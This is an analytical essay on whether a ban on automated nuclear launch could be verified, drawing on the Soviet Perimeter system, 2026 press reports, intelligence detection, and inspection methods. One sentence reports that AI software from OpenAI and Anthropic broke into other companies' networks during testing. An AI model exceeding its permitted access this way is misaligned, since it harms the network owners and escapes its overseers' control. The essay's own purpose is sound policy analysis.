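On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like a routine test, but Blair later learned that they were an exercise of the whole Perimeter system. The General Staff had sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy nuclear missile, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka.

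Soviet engineers flight-tested Perimeter's command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986. They had adapted it from an ordinary ballistic missile, so outsiders could easily have mistaken the tests for routine flights. Someone tracking the flights could record when and where each missile took off and where it went, but could not tell from the tracks alone that the command rocket had ordered another missile to launch.

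The rockets also had to broadcast, so a listening station might have picked up their signals during a test, though it is not publicly known whether one did. Even an analyst who worked out that the rocket was a radio relay would have had an innocent explanation, because the United States had a similar network, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Both countries wanted a way to send orders after an attack had destroyed their ground links. The same rocket can carry an order from a president, a duty officer or a computer, so identifying it as a relay would not have shown whether the launch system was automated.

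Outsiders could also see construction. Work on a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, began in 1982 under the name Object 1335. According to a Russian unit history that Podvig published in English translation, surveyors had confirmed that radio signals could pass through the rock. The builders could therefore bury the antennas, leaving less for a satellite to photograph. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals, but he said their antennas were for ordering submarines to fire. If Kosvinsky Kamen was one of these sites, the public knew about its construction before they knew about its connection with Perimeter.

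Outsiders could not tell from any of this what conditions the system checked, how long it waited, whether a person had to approve the launch, or whether the system was switched on. The preliminary command is a coded message, and a foreign agency that intercepted it would still have to distinguish it from the other coded messages a military sends while on alert.

### How the secret came out

Blair learned about the system by interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it, and published his findings in the *New York Times* in October 1993. *The Independent* reported the story the next day and noted that Blair had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and had worked at the Pentagon. Yarynich responded a few months later with an article in the *New York Times*, "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", and later wrote a book on nuclear command.

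The story reached a wider audience only in September 2009, when Hoffman's book came out and *Wired* published an article based on Yarynich's account. In a KPBS (2009) radio interview, the host said that few people had known of Perimeter until recently. That same month, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) made public the interviews that the Pentagon contractor had compiled into a study in 1995. The failure in the title concerns American judgments of Soviet intentions in general, rather than Perimeter specifically.

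It is much harder to establish what American agencies understood before 1993. No US intelligence assessment of Perimeter from the 1980s appears to be public. Blair says that American officials corroborated key details, so some people in the government knew a fair amount by then, but his article does not make clear whether they learned it from their own monitoring or from the same Russians who had recently begun to talk. There may be a classified file from 1985 that describes the whole system. On the public record, though, the agencies saw the 1984 flights, but the explanation came from people rather than from monitoring.

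Those people were free to talk largely because the Soviet Union had collapsed. A government considering an automated launch system today is unlikely to expect its own collapse, so it might reasonably think it could keep the launch rule secret for longer.

Even then, the first public description was probably wrong about whether the system was automated, which is the point that matters most for sanctions. Blair was a respected expert with inside sources and official corroboration, and the article described an apparatus that formed the launch order itself. If the policy that Schwartz and Horowitz propose had been in force in 1993, many governments would have accepted this as "intelligence indicating" an automated system. If Yarynich was right about the officers, those governments would have punished Russia for an automated system it had not built.

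### The 2026 reports

Russian officials have said little about Perimeter since then, but in 2011 the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it was operational. In August 2025 Donald Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines after Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand online.

The newest evidence, from September 2026, is in Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), an investigation the Danish outlet carried out with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. Danwatch had copied more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military purchases, using scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The documents show large deliveries to Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024, including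 more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. The Insider reports that investigators also counted at least 24 underground chambers in the documents and found heaps of excavated rock in satellite images.

Danwatch says that military analysts had believed for decades that the bunker was dormant, although Western intelligence had been watching the mountain since the Cold War. Podvig replies that the system was never switched off, so it could not have been reactivated. The unit history supports him, at least about the bunker, which was in operation all along. If Danwatch is right about what analysts believed, they knew where the bunker was but wrongly thought it was dormant. Podvig also points out that the bunker is only one of many reserve command posts, some of them airborne, so even complete knowledge of it would leave much of the command system unexamined.

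The claim about automation comes from Russian officers rather than from the purchases. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who took part in upgrading the site, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation on trial duty. Another officer wrote in 2025 that the facility had entered full service in 2023. Khalin has since written that it can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Khodorkovsky (2026) takes such testimony to mean that modernisation has made the final human decision unnecessary once someone activates the system in the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of Vladimir Putin and founded the Dossier Center, so his account is not an independent second source.

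Podvig doubts that much has changed, and says the automatic mode already existed in the 1980s. This appears to conflict with the 2006 website, where Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. The two statements may be about different things, since in 2006 Podvig was describing the command rockets and their radio links, whereas the 2026 article covers the whole retaliation procedure and distinguishes what it could do from how the Soviet Union ran it. But if the command posts have had a working automatic mode since the 1980s, Russia has had an automated nuclear launch system for about 40 years, even if it has never used that mode.

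Podvig also asks whether it matters if an officer deep in a mountain turns a key on seeing a red light or the signal behind the light goes straight to the launch circuit. Podvig worries more about how people and machines assess the early warning and decide to issue the preliminary command, since an officer who reacts mechanically adds little protection. That is a fair point about safety, but a ban on automated launch would have to treat the two arrangements differently. They might differ by only a few metres of wire, which nobody could detect by counting 600 kilometres of cable.

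The Kremlin and the Defence Ministry appear to have made no public comment on the reports. *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Strike System* (Esina, 2026), in the government newspaper, relayed the foreign journalists' findings. *Expert Kazakov* (Belkin, 2026), on the state broadcaster's site, quoted a political commentator who said that Perimeter had been modernised, ran around the clock and had never been switched off. That probably means crews are always on duty, which they can be without anyone having issued the preliminary command. In its statement of May 2026, the closest thing to a current official position, Russia said that humans play a "decisive role" but did not mention Perimeter's modes.

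### Why Perimeter gives no detection rate

Any estimate of the detection probability, d, from this history would depend on what counts as detection. Foreign agencies tracked the hardware in flight in 1984, before the system entered service in January 1985. The public learned the system's purpose in 1993, 14 years after the first test flight. Experts still disagree about the launch rule.

Even with an agreed standard, one case could not show how often outsiders detect such systems, because that would require counting the systems that stayed hidden. Researchers know about Perimeter because people talked about it, and they would not know about a system whose builders all kept quiet. The Soviet programme also depended on new rockets and a hollowed-out mountain, while a state that already has reliable communications might need far less construction. On the other hand, intelligence agencies have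 better tools than they had in 1984, and in 2024 journalists could copy Russian military purchase records from a public database.

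## Could intelligence agencies detect such a system today?

Intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing that a state was working on automated launch, but a much smaller chance of confirming that it had removed the last human decision. Most of the parts would also be used in a system under human control, and the two systems may differ by only a few lines of code. As with Perimeter, outsiders would probably have to learn the launch rule from someone who knew it, or from intercepted messages and stolen files.

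### From decision to activation

The decision to build would probably involve only a leader, a few generals and the head of a design institute. Satellites can't detect that decision, so an agency would need an informant in the group, an intercepted conversation or a hacked file. Public sources can show how much a government might want such a system. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Fear of a faster enemy gives a government a motive to automate, but it can have that fear for decades without acting on it.

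Procurement leaves more evidence. A builder might need cable, hardened computers, radio equipment and underground rooms. Satellites can photograph the digging, and public tenders may list the purchases, as they did for Perimeter's bunker. An informant or hacker at a supplier could learn what it delivered, and perhaps what the equipment was for. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study that used public data to work out how China stores, tests, guards and transports its warheads from a central site in the Qinling Mountains. But a launch program doesn't need the guarded buildings and vehicles that warheads do, and a state with a modern command network might not have to buy anything new for it.

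A small team could write the software inside a military institute. A fixed-rule program would not need a large data centre, which a satellite might spot. The programmers might publish research on related problems, such as combining radar and satellite data, but they would be unlikely to publish the launch rule. A member of the team could still describe the rule to a foreign agency, or a hacker could copy the code. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states are very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The owner would guard it closely for the same reason.

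Engineers then have to connect the software to the warning sensors at one end and the launchers at the other. Trenches and new antennas are visible from above, and stolen network diagrams could reveal the connection. Even if an agency can't decrypt messages, their timing and destination may show that a warning centre has started sending data straight to missile units. However, armed forces regularly upgrade their communications, and a backup route for human orders would look much the same.

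Tests may offer the best chance of detection, because few leaders would rely on an untested system. If a missile unit used to take ten minutes to respond to a simulated warning and now takes two seconds, the state has probably removed a human step. A listening station might notice the change. The state could disguise the change by adding a delay, or avoid revealing it by running the software on recorded data in a closed room. The software doesn't need a flight test like the 1984 Perimeter test, which involved real missiles.

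Training could expose an automated launch system, because every course adds people who might talk and manuals sit on more computers than launch code does. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz directs, argues that armed forces benefit from a technology by building it into training, doctrine and routines, and that they do this slowly. Slow adoption would give an intelligence agency time to detect the system. But an automated launch system needs fewer trained people than most weapons because it is designed to operate without them. It might require only some technicians and the few officers able to switch it on.

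A state could activate the system just by sending a coded message or turning a key. Intelligence agencies might intercept extra radio traffic or see mobile launchers leaving their bases in satellite images, but both happen in any serious crisis. Agencies might therefore miss the activation unless the state announced it as blackmail, and sanctions imposed after activation would be too late to prevent construction.

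Breaking into the command network is the most direct way to find out what the software does, but it is also the most dangerous. AI has made hacking easier. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, reports that software from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing. A nuclear command network should be much harder to enter, and a state that discovered an intruder could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to read the code or disable the missiles. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese specialists warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The break-in would also give a state that already fears a strike on its leadership another reason to automate.

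### The last connection

Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". During earlier arms control, countries could use satellites to watch a state build submarines and missile silos, and they could observe its missile tests. Satellite images cannot show what happens inside the buildings where people develop AI. Even access to the computer would not be enough, because its function depends on the code actually running on it, and a determined owner could disguise that code's purpose fairly easily.

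This argument is hard to fault when applied to the final step. A command computer might receive warning data, prepare a launch order and wait for an officer to approve it. Engineers could automate the launch by programming the computer to send the order if nobody responds within five minutes. The radars, cables and bunker would stay the same, and the officer would still be at the same desk. The engineers could also install the change without the officer's knowledge and leave it switched off, so that the system behaved exactly like a human-controlled one until someone activated it.

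But Lin writes about limits on military AI in general, including programs that help find an enemy's submarines. An automated launch system is easier to look for because it has to be connected to nuclear weapons. How much evidence it leaves depends on how the state launches its missiles now. If a crew has to drive a launcher to a firing site, raise the missile and turn keys, engineers must replace those steps with machinery on every launcher. The state must also rewrite its drills, and hundreds of soldiers would notice. Russia's silo missiles can already launch on a radio order without their crews, so Russia would have little visible work left. The argument is therefore stronger for states that have already automated the later steps than for those that still depend on crews.

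A new link between sensors and launchers, or a missing crew step, could have an explanation other than automated launch. A state might add the link so that crews can take cover, or cut the step so that a president's order arrives sooner. An analyst who found both changes, along with a test in which the missiles responded within seconds, would have a much stronger case than one who found only one of the three.

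### How sure is sure enough?

The earlier illustration assumed a 5% prior (the probability before any new evidence), a 60% detection probability and a 10% false accusation rate, so an alarm meant only a 24% chance that the system existed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easier to apply repeatedly using odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. An alarm is six times as likely if the system exists as if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 19, or 24%. A second alarm from an equally good, independent source raises them to 36 to 19, or 65%, and a third to 216 to 19, or 92%.

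Governments could therefore wait for several sources to agree before imposing a penalty, but a stricter rule also lets more builders escape punishment. The table compares four rules, again using illustrative figures and assuming that every source is as reliable as the first. The last column applies the deterrence formula, q × (d − f) × C, with q = 0.5 and C = 40.

| Accuse when | Detection probability (d) | False accusation rate (f) | Chance that an accusation is right | Expected extra penalty |
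|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only source raises an alarm | 60% | 10% | 24% | 10 |
| Both of two sources do | 36% | 1% | 65% | 7 |
| At least two of three sources do | 65% | 2.8% | 55% | 12.4 |
| All three sources do | 22% | 0.1% | 92% | 4.3 |

If the builder's gain is 10, only the two-out-of-three rule deters it. That rule also catches slightly more builders than a single source does, while making far fewer false accusations. But 45% of its accusations would still be wrong, which is a lot for a penalty that could cause a crisis between nuclear powers. Requiring all three sources to agree would make most accusations correct but would miss nearly four out of five builders. It would probably be better to respond to a first alarm by collecting more intelligence and asking questions in private, and to keep severe sanctions for cases supported by several sources.

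Analysts' prior estimate matters as much as the evidence. If they had given a state a 20% chance of building the system, perhaps because it already had a semi-automatic one, a single alarm would raise their estimate to 60%. An allied government whose estimate started at 1% would reach only about 6% on the same evidence. The two governments could therefore trust the same intelligence completely and still disagree about whether to impose sanctions.

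Extra sources help most when their errors are independent. Two agencies that rely on the same defector have, in effect, one source. The American officials who corroborated Blair's account of Perimeter in 1993 may have heard it from the same Russians he did. An informant's description of the launch rule and an unusually fast response in an exercise would make a better pair, because an error in one would be unlikely to cause an error in the other.

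AI could lead several agencies to make the same error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report, circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate it, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. If several agencies gave the same intercepts to similar models, the models might all make the same mistake, and the agencies might treat their agreement as confirmation.

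### What is known about China

Outsiders know a good deal about China's nuclear hardware. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, and the *New York Times* reports about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. The Pentagon concluded in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles so that it can fire back before they explode, which specialists call an early warning counterstrike. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that the sensors and the command chain reveal more about changes in Chinese doctrine than the growing number of warheads does. That seems right, but a radar that makes a fast launch possible does not show whether a person or a computer would order it.

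The command system is harder to study. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) reported that China was automating parts of the system. The Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies in Future PLA Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* found early signs that the Chinese military was interested in using AI for warning, decision support and targeting. Neither the automation nor the interest in AI amounts to handing the launch decision to a machine.

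The most careful public assessment, Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), considers China unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system. It cites a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against one, as well as Xi's statement with Biden. But it also finds that China values speed highly. A text from November 2025 praised the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control. An analyst looking for missing human steps would want to know whether those measures included human checks, such as a second officer's approval, or only things like passwords and paperwork.

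Richter and Tom are more worried about how China confirms a warning, because it probably has no equivalent of the American rule that radar must confirm what infrared satellites report. Chinese researchers, some of them linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, are working on software that merges data from several sensors into a single assessment. Merging can correct for a fault in one sensor, but it makes a warning harder to trace to its source. Signs of a safer approach would include a separate assessment for each type of sensor, or more discussion of false alarms by political leaders. Richter and Tom found few such signs, though they say nobody can be very confident about such a secret system.

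This research is a reason to worry about false alarms, but it is weak evidence of automated launch, because China would want better warning whether or not a human made the launch decision. According to an earlier Jamestown Foundation article, the move towards launching on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process the data behind a nuclear decision. Suppose we would expect to see such research in 95% of states building automated launch and in 90% of other states. Finding it would then raise a 5% probability that a state was building automated launch to only about 5.3%.

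Claims that China is considering a dead hand are more speculative. In August 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported concerns that Beijing might want a system that could fire its missiles if a first strike killed its leaders. They arose because, at talks in Geneva that May, China had rejected American proposals to limit AI in nuclear decisions. The article also included a more ordinary explanation for the rejection, that Chinese officials thought even discussing such systems would undermine deterrence. Three months later, Xi joined Biden in supporting human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

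Secrecy encourages guesswork. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes how uncertainty has led some American officials to assume the worst, for example that China has abandoned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Such outcomes are possible, according to the paper, but not necessarily the most likely. Officials could similarly accuse China of automating launch on the basis of a silo field and some papers on sensor software. No public evidence shows that China is building such a system, but the public evidence would probably look much the same if it were.

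### Publishing the evidence

An agency that found good evidence would have to decide how much of it to reveal. Other governments would want proof before they gave up trade, but the proof may show how the agency got it. If only five people know the launch rule, an accurate description of it could be enough to expose the informant.

American officials faced this dilemma in February 2024 over a Russian anti-satellite weapon. Mike Turner, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, called on President Biden to declassify information about an unnamed threat so that the United States and its allies could discuss a response openly. NPR's *Russia is working on a weapon to destroy satellites* (2024) quotes the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, who warned in response that disclosing sources and methods could reduce American options. Journalists soon reported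 what the threat was, and according to SpaceNews, their stories put pressure on the White House to confirm it.

The next day John Kirby, the national security spokesman, confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite capability but had not deployed it. He refused to say whether it was a nuclear weapon, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2024). The United States had known about the project in general terms for many months, if not a few years, but its agencies had become more confident about the details only in the preceding weeks. Officials had planned to check that publication would not endanger their sources, consult Congress and allies, and approach Russia in private before releasing anything.

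Russia dismissed the claim. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, suggested in remarks carried by RFE/RL that the White House was using a ruse to get an aid bill through Congress. Little evidence had been published, so people outside government had to decide which side they trusted more. The American account has since become more widely accepted, at least among American specialists. Schwartz and Horowitz list a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon among the systems Russia is developing, as though this were no longer in dispute.

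Other countries would be harder to convince of a claim about launch software than of one about a space weapon, which they can track in orbit. PBS's *Russia has obtained troubling capability for anti-satellite space weapon, White House says* notes that the United States has also released many intelligence findings about Russian plans and operations in Ukraine. Some predictions of that kind soon prove right or wrong. Launch software might sit unused for decades without anyone getting a chance to check the accusation.

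Governments could partly avoid the dilemma by publishing satellite photographs and purchase records, which don't endanger an informant. But the owner of the records might then restrict access to them, and neither the photographs nor the records would show the launch rule. Officials could instead show the secret evidence to a few trusted allies. That might be enough for the allies to impose sanctions together, but it would do little to persuade China or India, whose trade would matter most if the accused state were Russia. Publishing everything might persuade more governments, but the agency could lose its best source. It would then find it harder to tell whether the builder had later dismantled the system, which governments would need to know before lifting the sanctions.

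## Could inspections verify a ban?

Intelligence agencies would struggle to learn a state's launch rule from outside, so a ban might depend on inspectors whom that state lets in. The inspectors could probably confirm that a person controls one declared route for launch orders, but they could not rule out a second, undeclared route.

### How good is good enough?

Imperfect verification can be enough. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted to detect any "militarily significant" breach of a treaty in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, missing a few hidden missiles is acceptable if each side has thousands of warheads. Mittelsteadt adds that even a method that falls short of this standard can help, as long as it leaves a potential cheat unsure of getting away with it.

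A ban on automated launch falls well short of Nitze's standard. A single working connection between sensors and missiles is a full violation, so no breach is minor enough to overlook. If engineers have already prepared everything else, other states may have very little time to respond. It is also unclear what response would deny the violator its benefit. A government that wants guaranteed retaliation still has it after inspectors find the system, unless someone can make it dismantle the system. A government that wants the system for blackmail might welcome the discovery, because an inspectors' report would make its threat more believable.

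### Counting missiles

Inspectors of missile treaties could count physical objects. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the United States and the Soviet Union first relied on satellites to check each other's forces. Under later treaties, each side also declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked the declarations with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurement. Each side also tracked the other's missile tests by radar. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these systems.

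Inspectors did worse when a state left something out of its declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though those states gave up or were found out before they had a bomb. The IAEA also has an advantage that software inspectors would lack, because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

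A rule about who decides gives inspectors nothing to count, since a state can break it without changing any of its equipment.

American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. Researchers disagree about what had made the missiles easier to count. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. A decade later, the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. If this second explanation is right, a system's design can matter as much to verification as how closely others monitor it. A state that wanted to prove it had kept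 humans in control could design its launch network to make that easy to see.

### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control usually fails because inspectors learn too much. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep an agreement if:

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × W − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and d is the chance that monitors catch an effort still under way. S is the most the other side could offer as a reward for complying, W is what success would gain the state compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The values used here are again illustrative, with S at 10, W at 40 and k at 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need to catch about 22% of unfinished efforts, and if it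 has a 25% chance, they need to catch about 87%.

A launch program that a small team can finish quickly and cheaply looks more like the second case. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns immediately when an effort succeeds. That may be true when a state tests a bomb, but launch software could go unnoticed for years, so monitors would have to do even better than the formula implies.

Inspectors checking whether a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. Past a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by using what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can prove its compliance before it reaches that level. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without it, a state could always open up enough to satisfy inspectors, however tempting it was to cheat.

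Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

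Negotiators have sometimes found ways to check for banned weapons without exposing secrets about permitted ones. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at almost any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same terms in its own factories. For the INF Treaty, American officials devised a sensor for one missile factory. It could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

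It is hard to imagine a similar sensor for a launch network. To judge whether a human controls the launch, inspectors would want to know which command posts can send the order, how they communicate, and what happens if they lose contact with the capital. Someone planning a decapitation strike would want the same information. Governments that fear such a strike have the strongest motive to automate, so they would also have the most to fear from inspections.

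Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether the state was complying. That would work if both sides trusted the inspectors to be competent and to keep everything else they learned secret. After Iraq, a government that fears an American strike might not trust them.

### Where automated launch fits

Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies on two dimensions. A technology is distinguishable if outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. That depends on how it looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A technology is integrated if armed forces or businesses use it widely. Inspectors who check one use of an integrated technology may learn about many others.

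States have found it easiest to control technologies that have few uses and whose military uses are easy to tell from civilian ones, such as long-range missiles from the 1970s onwards. They have mostly failed to control technologies that are widely used and whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

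The study leaves out communications systems and components, so it does not classify launch networks. Inspectors would also have to distinguish between two military uses, rather than between a military use and a civilian one. Still, automated launch would score about as low as possible on distinguishability, because the computers look the same, the programmers do similar work, and conversion could take minutes.

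Integration is harder to judge. A nuclear command network has no civilian use and few military ones, so it resembles nuclear fuel production, where states have accepted intrusive inspections. But states accepted those inspections because an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the rest of a country's defences. An inspector in a nuclear command post could do enormous damage just by learning about that post. Integration may also be increasing, since Kimball says the Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. Automated launch therefore probably belongs in or very close to the dead zone.

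### Tools for inspecting software

Mittelsteadt proposes several ways to check whether AI controls a weapon. Engineers would still need to develop these ideas, which Mittelsteadt intended for machines such as military drones rather than nuclear command.

The most useful idea is to inspect only part of the system. The owner divides it into quarantine zones, which stay secret, and verification zones, which inspectors may examine. Inspectors assume that any quarantine zone could contain AI. On a drone, the part that releases the weapon would be a verification zone, and inspectors would trace every instruction that could reach it. They could conclude that a human is in control if every instruction comes from a human operator through parts they have examined, but not if an instruction could come from a quarantine zone, because a machine might be giving the order. A checkpoint between the zones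 could let navigation software send the target's coordinates but block any command to fire.

This approach might suit nuclear launch quite well, because a state could keep its sensors and war plans secret and show inspectors only the last stage before the order goes out.

Inspectors could also look for the specialised chips that run most advanced AI. This would reveal less about the owner's secrets, but Mittelsteadt warns that ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. The method is nearly useless for nuclear launch systems, because a fixed-rule program that launches when contact with the capital is lost would run on almost any computer.

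After inspectors approve a program, they need to know whether its owner later changes it. They can check with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a program of any length into a short string of characters. Even a tiny change to the program produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the program from the string. Inspectors can therefore keep the string without learning any secrets, then compute it again on their next visit. If the two strings match, the code they checked has not changed. They would still need to establish that this code, and no other, controls the launch. A legitimate security update would also change the string, so every update would require another inspection or leave inspectors suspicious.

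The last method uses the faint electromagnetic radiation, known as Van Eck radiation, that computers emit as they run. A sensor could record a computer's normal pattern and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a very similar technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can also alter the pattern, so researchers would need to do more testing to learn how often the sensor would raise false alarms. A launch program could avoid detection by staying inactive, because code emits nothing until it runs. The sensor might not detect the program until someone switched it on during a crisis. Few armed forces would, in any case, want a foreign sensor next to a nuclear command computer.

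### Inspecting one launch channel

Suppose two rivals agree to a ban and one opens a command post to the other's inspectors. Warning computers send their results to a display. Two officers watch the display and turn keys at a console if the president orders a launch. The console sends the order through a checkpoint to a radio transmitter, which can reach a field of missile silos. The owner lets the inspectors examine the console, checkpoint and transmitter but keeps the warning computers secret.

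The inspectors first trace the cables and find that orders reach the transmitter only from the checkpoint, and reach the checkpoint only from the console. They read the checkpoint's code, which might be only a few hundred lines long, and record its hash. They then ask the owner to simulate an attack while the officers leave their keys unturned. The display shows incoming missiles, but the transmitter sends nothing. When the officers turn their keys, it sends a test message. Finally, the inspectors put tamper-evident seals on the cabinets.

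The inspectors have good evidence that, on the day of the visit, this channel needed two people to send an order. If the seals and the hash are unchanged a year later, it probably needed two people all year. The inspectors have not learned whether the warning computers are reliable, or whether the officers would ever question the computers' warnings.

Suppose the state has a second, undeclared transmitter inside a mountain 200 kilometres from its declared command post. This transmitter has its own sensors, a program that decides when to fire, and a copy of the launch codes. The silos accept any order with the right codes, whether a person or a program sent it. The declared command post would pass every test even though the state had an automated nuclear launch system.

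The inspectors could go to the silos and insist that each one accept orders only from the declared transmitter. But China alone has hundreds of silos, and other launchers move by road or under the sea. Relying on one transmitter would also let an enemy disable the whole force by destroying that transmitter. Nuclear-armed states build backup channels for this reason, and Perimeter's command rockets were one of them. A state that declared all its backups would give a potential attacker a list of targets. If it kept even one secret, the inspectors could not be sure that it was obeying the ban.

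Inspections could still make cheating riskier. Suppose outside intelligence has a 10% chance of discovering a few changed lines of code in an existing channel, and a 30% chance of discovering a new channel, which needs cables, antennas and staff. Without inspections, a cheating state would change the code and face a 10% risk of discovery. If inspectors reliably check the declared channels, it has to build a new one and face a 30% risk, even if the inspectors never find it. If other states punish half the violations they detect, the penalty is 40 units and there are no false accusations, the expected penalty triples from 2 to 6 units. That still would not deter a state that stood to gain 10. A state that already had a secret backup channel could also automate that one and avoid much of the extra risk.

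### Separation, reporting and talks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin concluded that limits on AI in nuclear command would be unverifiable. This is right if verification means ruling out every hidden channel, but too pessimistic if the aim is only to make cheating more likely to fail, because inspections could still close off the easiest way to cheat.

Specialists writing for the Arms Control Association have focused on safeguards that states could adopt now. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), from the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Kimball proposes keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and adding "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop a command system from using nuclear weapons without human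 approval. For more on these ideas, Kimball refers readers to José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's December 2025 article in the same magazine on the "transparency paradox" in nuclear command.

Physical separation would make inspection easier, because checking that no cable connects two systems is much simpler than understanding a complicated program. To cover fixed-rule systems, the separation would have to be between launch authority and any automatic warning system, whether or not it used AI. Inspectors could confirm the separation only at places they could visit, so they could still miss a hidden channel elsewhere.

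Kimball presents separation mainly as a way to prevent accidents, though, and it could do that without inspectors. A government that worries about its own software has a good reason to keep the separation in place. Kimball and Lin disagree less than it first appears, because Lin is asking whether a state could catch a determined cheat, while Kimball's safeguards would mostly help states that want to avoid launching by mistake.

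Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in their command systems. Some reports might be false, but even those can help inspectors by giving them specific written claims about a state's command network to disprove. Regular meetings could also help governments agree on what "human control" requires before one accuses another of giving it up. The main obstacle is that most nuclear-armed states voted against the UN resolution that invited voluntary reports of this kind.

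Perry World House is more hopeful about negotiations. It argues that AI will make an agreement obsolete more slowly than people often claim, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. It also notes that companies' AI standards and testing practices are already partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Those standards could help with an agreement on how to test AI for early warning, but they would help much less with a hidden launch programme, which might not use commercial AI at all.

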